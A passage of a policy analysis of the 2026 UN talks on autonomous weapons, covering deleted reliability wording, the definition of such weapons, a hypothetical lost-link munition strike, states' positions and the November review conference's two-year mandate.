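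The two "not mentioned" entries for predictability and reliability hide a change of course. In January 2026, some participants in the talks complained that earlier wording on both was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will, which publishes reports on disarmament meetings. The chair restored it. Ireland says his draft of 5 June recognised the need for predictability, reliability and traceability, and on 3 September Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability that were still in the text. They disappeared in the last day and a half of talks. (Brazil told the preparatory meeting that all earlier drafts had contained this wording, but the December one didn't.)

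Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The chair gave one reason for resistance on 3 September, saying that some delegations didn't regard certain terms in one paragraph as agreed terms in IHL or as having a shared meaning (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He seems to have meant these words. The objection is partly fair, because "reliable" could mean almost anything without an error rate. However, states have used the term "excessive" harm since 1977 without an agreed measure for it.

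According to the chair, the adopted report still requires that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This is a weaker safeguard, because a commander may understand that a munition fails to detect most people in thick smoke, but understanding this doesn't improve its detection. Losing traceability also matters to investigators, since it was the closest the text came to requiring that the records they need be kept.

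The report's definition of these weapons is an improvement. Before adoption, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair recorded how the group understood the definition. It is based on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. Like the US directive, it covers a weapon whose software chooses targets from within a class, but not one that can attack only a particular group of targets that people have selected.

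The definition is stricter in one respect than the US directive, because it depends on what a weapon can do rather than how it is intended to work. A munition that needs an operator while its link works, but can search and strike alone once the link fails, is capable of autonomous attack from launch. It is less clear whether the definition covers a munition that carries the software for this but has it switched off.

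### A strike after the link is lost

Suppose the munition over the hypothetical district loses its link at 13:59, before the operator has marked a target. It keeps searching and hits the flatbed carrying drainpipes at 14:30.

The December draft's rule on effects would probably forbid this use. In this district, a truck that scores 0.95 has about a 2% chance of being a launcher. If the commander knew this when he set the threshold at 0.95, he could anticipate that the munition would probably hit the wrong vehicle, and he did too little to limit the effects. If he didn't know, he failed to anticipate them. The rule might allow this use in a few streets where launchers were common and tests had shown that the scores were sound.

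Without that prohibition, a lawyer would have to argue from the existing rules on distinction, precautions and indiscriminate attacks. Brazil says the prohibition already follows from existing IHL. If so, deleting it removed a sentence that a lawyer could have cited but didn't change what the commander may do.

The December draft also recommends, but does not require, that a person assess the effects of the munition selecting and engaging targets. A commander who had never considered what the munition would do on its own would not have followed this recommendation.

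A more careful commander could satisfy most of the December measures and still let the munition search for targets without a communications link. He would need to assess the risk beforehand and confine the munition to one district, forty minutes and one type of target. The number of engagements is already limited because a loitering munition can strike only once. Because the measures say "and/or", a munition that no longer receives commands can comply by destroying itself when the forty minutes are up, but this would not protect the driver of the flatbed at 14:30.

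Turkey's statement on 4 September supports this permissive reading. It said that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. If so, losing the communications link would not in itself breach the proposed rules. No other delegation responded, but the session was called to record statements, so their silence doesn't imply agreement. Turkey's interpretation doesn't bind other states, but it is plausible, since the December draft never mentions communications and Italy described control as direct or indirect.

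In the easier case, a human operator has chosen a launcher as the target, and a row of flats blocks the communications link ten seconds before impact. Nothing in the December draft or in the accounts of the adopted report would require the munition to break off the attack.

From the available descriptions, neither text specifies how certain an identification must be, how long a permission remains valid, or whether a munition may lower its threshold when it can no longer contact a person. In the earlier example, the threshold fell from 0.995 to 0.952 when the link broke. The December clause on mission parameters might have applied if a threshold counts as a parameter and the drop counts as significant. The supplier would reply that a person had intervened by writing the program that lowers the threshold.

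Turkey also anticipated that argument, saying that paragraph 36D, apparently this clause, would not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. The clause seems to have been deleted later that night, since France and Norway both listed its subject among the gaps. For weapons that may lose their communications link, this looks like the most serious deletion after that of the prohibition on effects.

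### Whether the rules should bind

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. In August 2026, the ICRC said the aim was to prevent the least acceptable uses, "not to ban all autonomous weapons" (ICRC, 2026). Its president joined the UN secretary-general that month in warning that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (Al-Monitor, 2026). A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have made the ten quadcopters that reportedly attacked soldiers near Bakhmut unlawful, however accurately they distinguished soldiers from civilians.

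Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate. If consensus failed, any state could propose a protocol under Article 8 of the convention, and a conference would have to meet if a majority of parties, at least 65, agreed. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations by September. That would be enough if they all agreed to a conference, but some of them may not, since the major military powers may ignore it.

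In September, Singapore called a binding treaty the "gold standard" but said it would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out. Stop Killer Robots answers that states that still value international law must go ahead without the others.

Russia and the United States hold that existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions or bans. It thinks the weapons could reduce the harm that IHL exists to limit. It accepts that people must control them but wants each state to decide how. The United States was more supportive of the group's work and asked for several more years to clarify how existing rules apply. It proposed subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about states' own practice.

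A middle group of states wants agreed rules but is willing to decide later whether those rules should be legally binding. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Japan wants rules "that can command consensus". Norway and Switzerland lean further towards a treaty, though both would accept one that combined binding rules with softer commitments. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore circulated a paper of options instead of backing a single route.

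The case for relying on existing law is strong when a commander clearly violates it, for example by deliberately attacking a civilian petrol station. It is weaker where states interpret the same law differently, as they do on how much doubt rules out an attack. Austria warned in September against "a myriad of national approaches". A treaty would resolve these differences only if its text were more specific than the law it restated. Even if the report that delegates described became binding, it would not specify what a munition must do when it loses its communications link, and national legislators could settle that question sooner.

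### Limits for populated areas

In March 2026, the ICRC (2026) warned of a trend towards looser constraints on where autonomous weapons are used and what they target. The December draft limits their use to a "defined perimeter", but a commander can draw that perimeter around a city as easily as around desert.

The ICRC's working paper for the August session proposes a rule that would do more in cities, although the rule is about targets. It would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature" (ICRC 2026). Such weapons could attack a rocket launcher but not a flat that fighters are shooting from. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have been off limits to them even if army vehicles had refuelled there.

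Under the rule, reviewers would not have to decide whether software can judge how people are using a building. The rule would also have a military disadvantage. A commander whose troops were under fire from a flat would have to use a weapon for which a person selects the target, and the enemy could try to jam it. The rule would not have prevented the strike on the flatbed, because the munition was searching for launchers and misidentified the flatbed as one.

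Before and during the preparatory meeting, some other delegations proposed that the review conference take up explosive weapons in populated areas, a subject much wider than autonomy. Russia called the idea "untenable" in a statement that doesn't name those delegations. It argued that the real issue is compliance with existing rules such as Additional Protocol I, that those rules are sufficient, and that the subject may fall outside the convention.

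The point about compliance has some merit, because proportionality already forbids using a warhead that would do excessive harm in a crowded street. But proportionality doesn't specify how long a munition may search that street unsupervised. Russia also said the conference should take up new topics only if they already have consensus, which would let any party that dislikes a proposal for cities block discussion of it.

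### The vote and the November conference

In October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC describes it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews. A November 2025 resolution had won 156 votes, according to Asia Times. Such resolutions are not binding, and in Geneva the 163 states still needed the agreement of states that opposed a treaty.

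The CCW's review conference, which meets every five years, opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference settled on "develop".

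The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. It could recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The secretary-general had wanted states to finish a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

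Both reactions are reasonable. The new mandate is for an instrument itself, while the old one was for elements that might go into one. But the states that removed the wording on reliability in September can do so again, because the group still needs their consent. Campaigners had warned after the March session against deleting paragraphs to reach consensus, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Negotiators will face the same temptation during another two years of talks under the same consensus rule.

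The two years end around November 2028. The US Army wants to field its new autonomous systems by September 2028, so national reviewers will probably have to approve or reject some of them before the group recommends anything.
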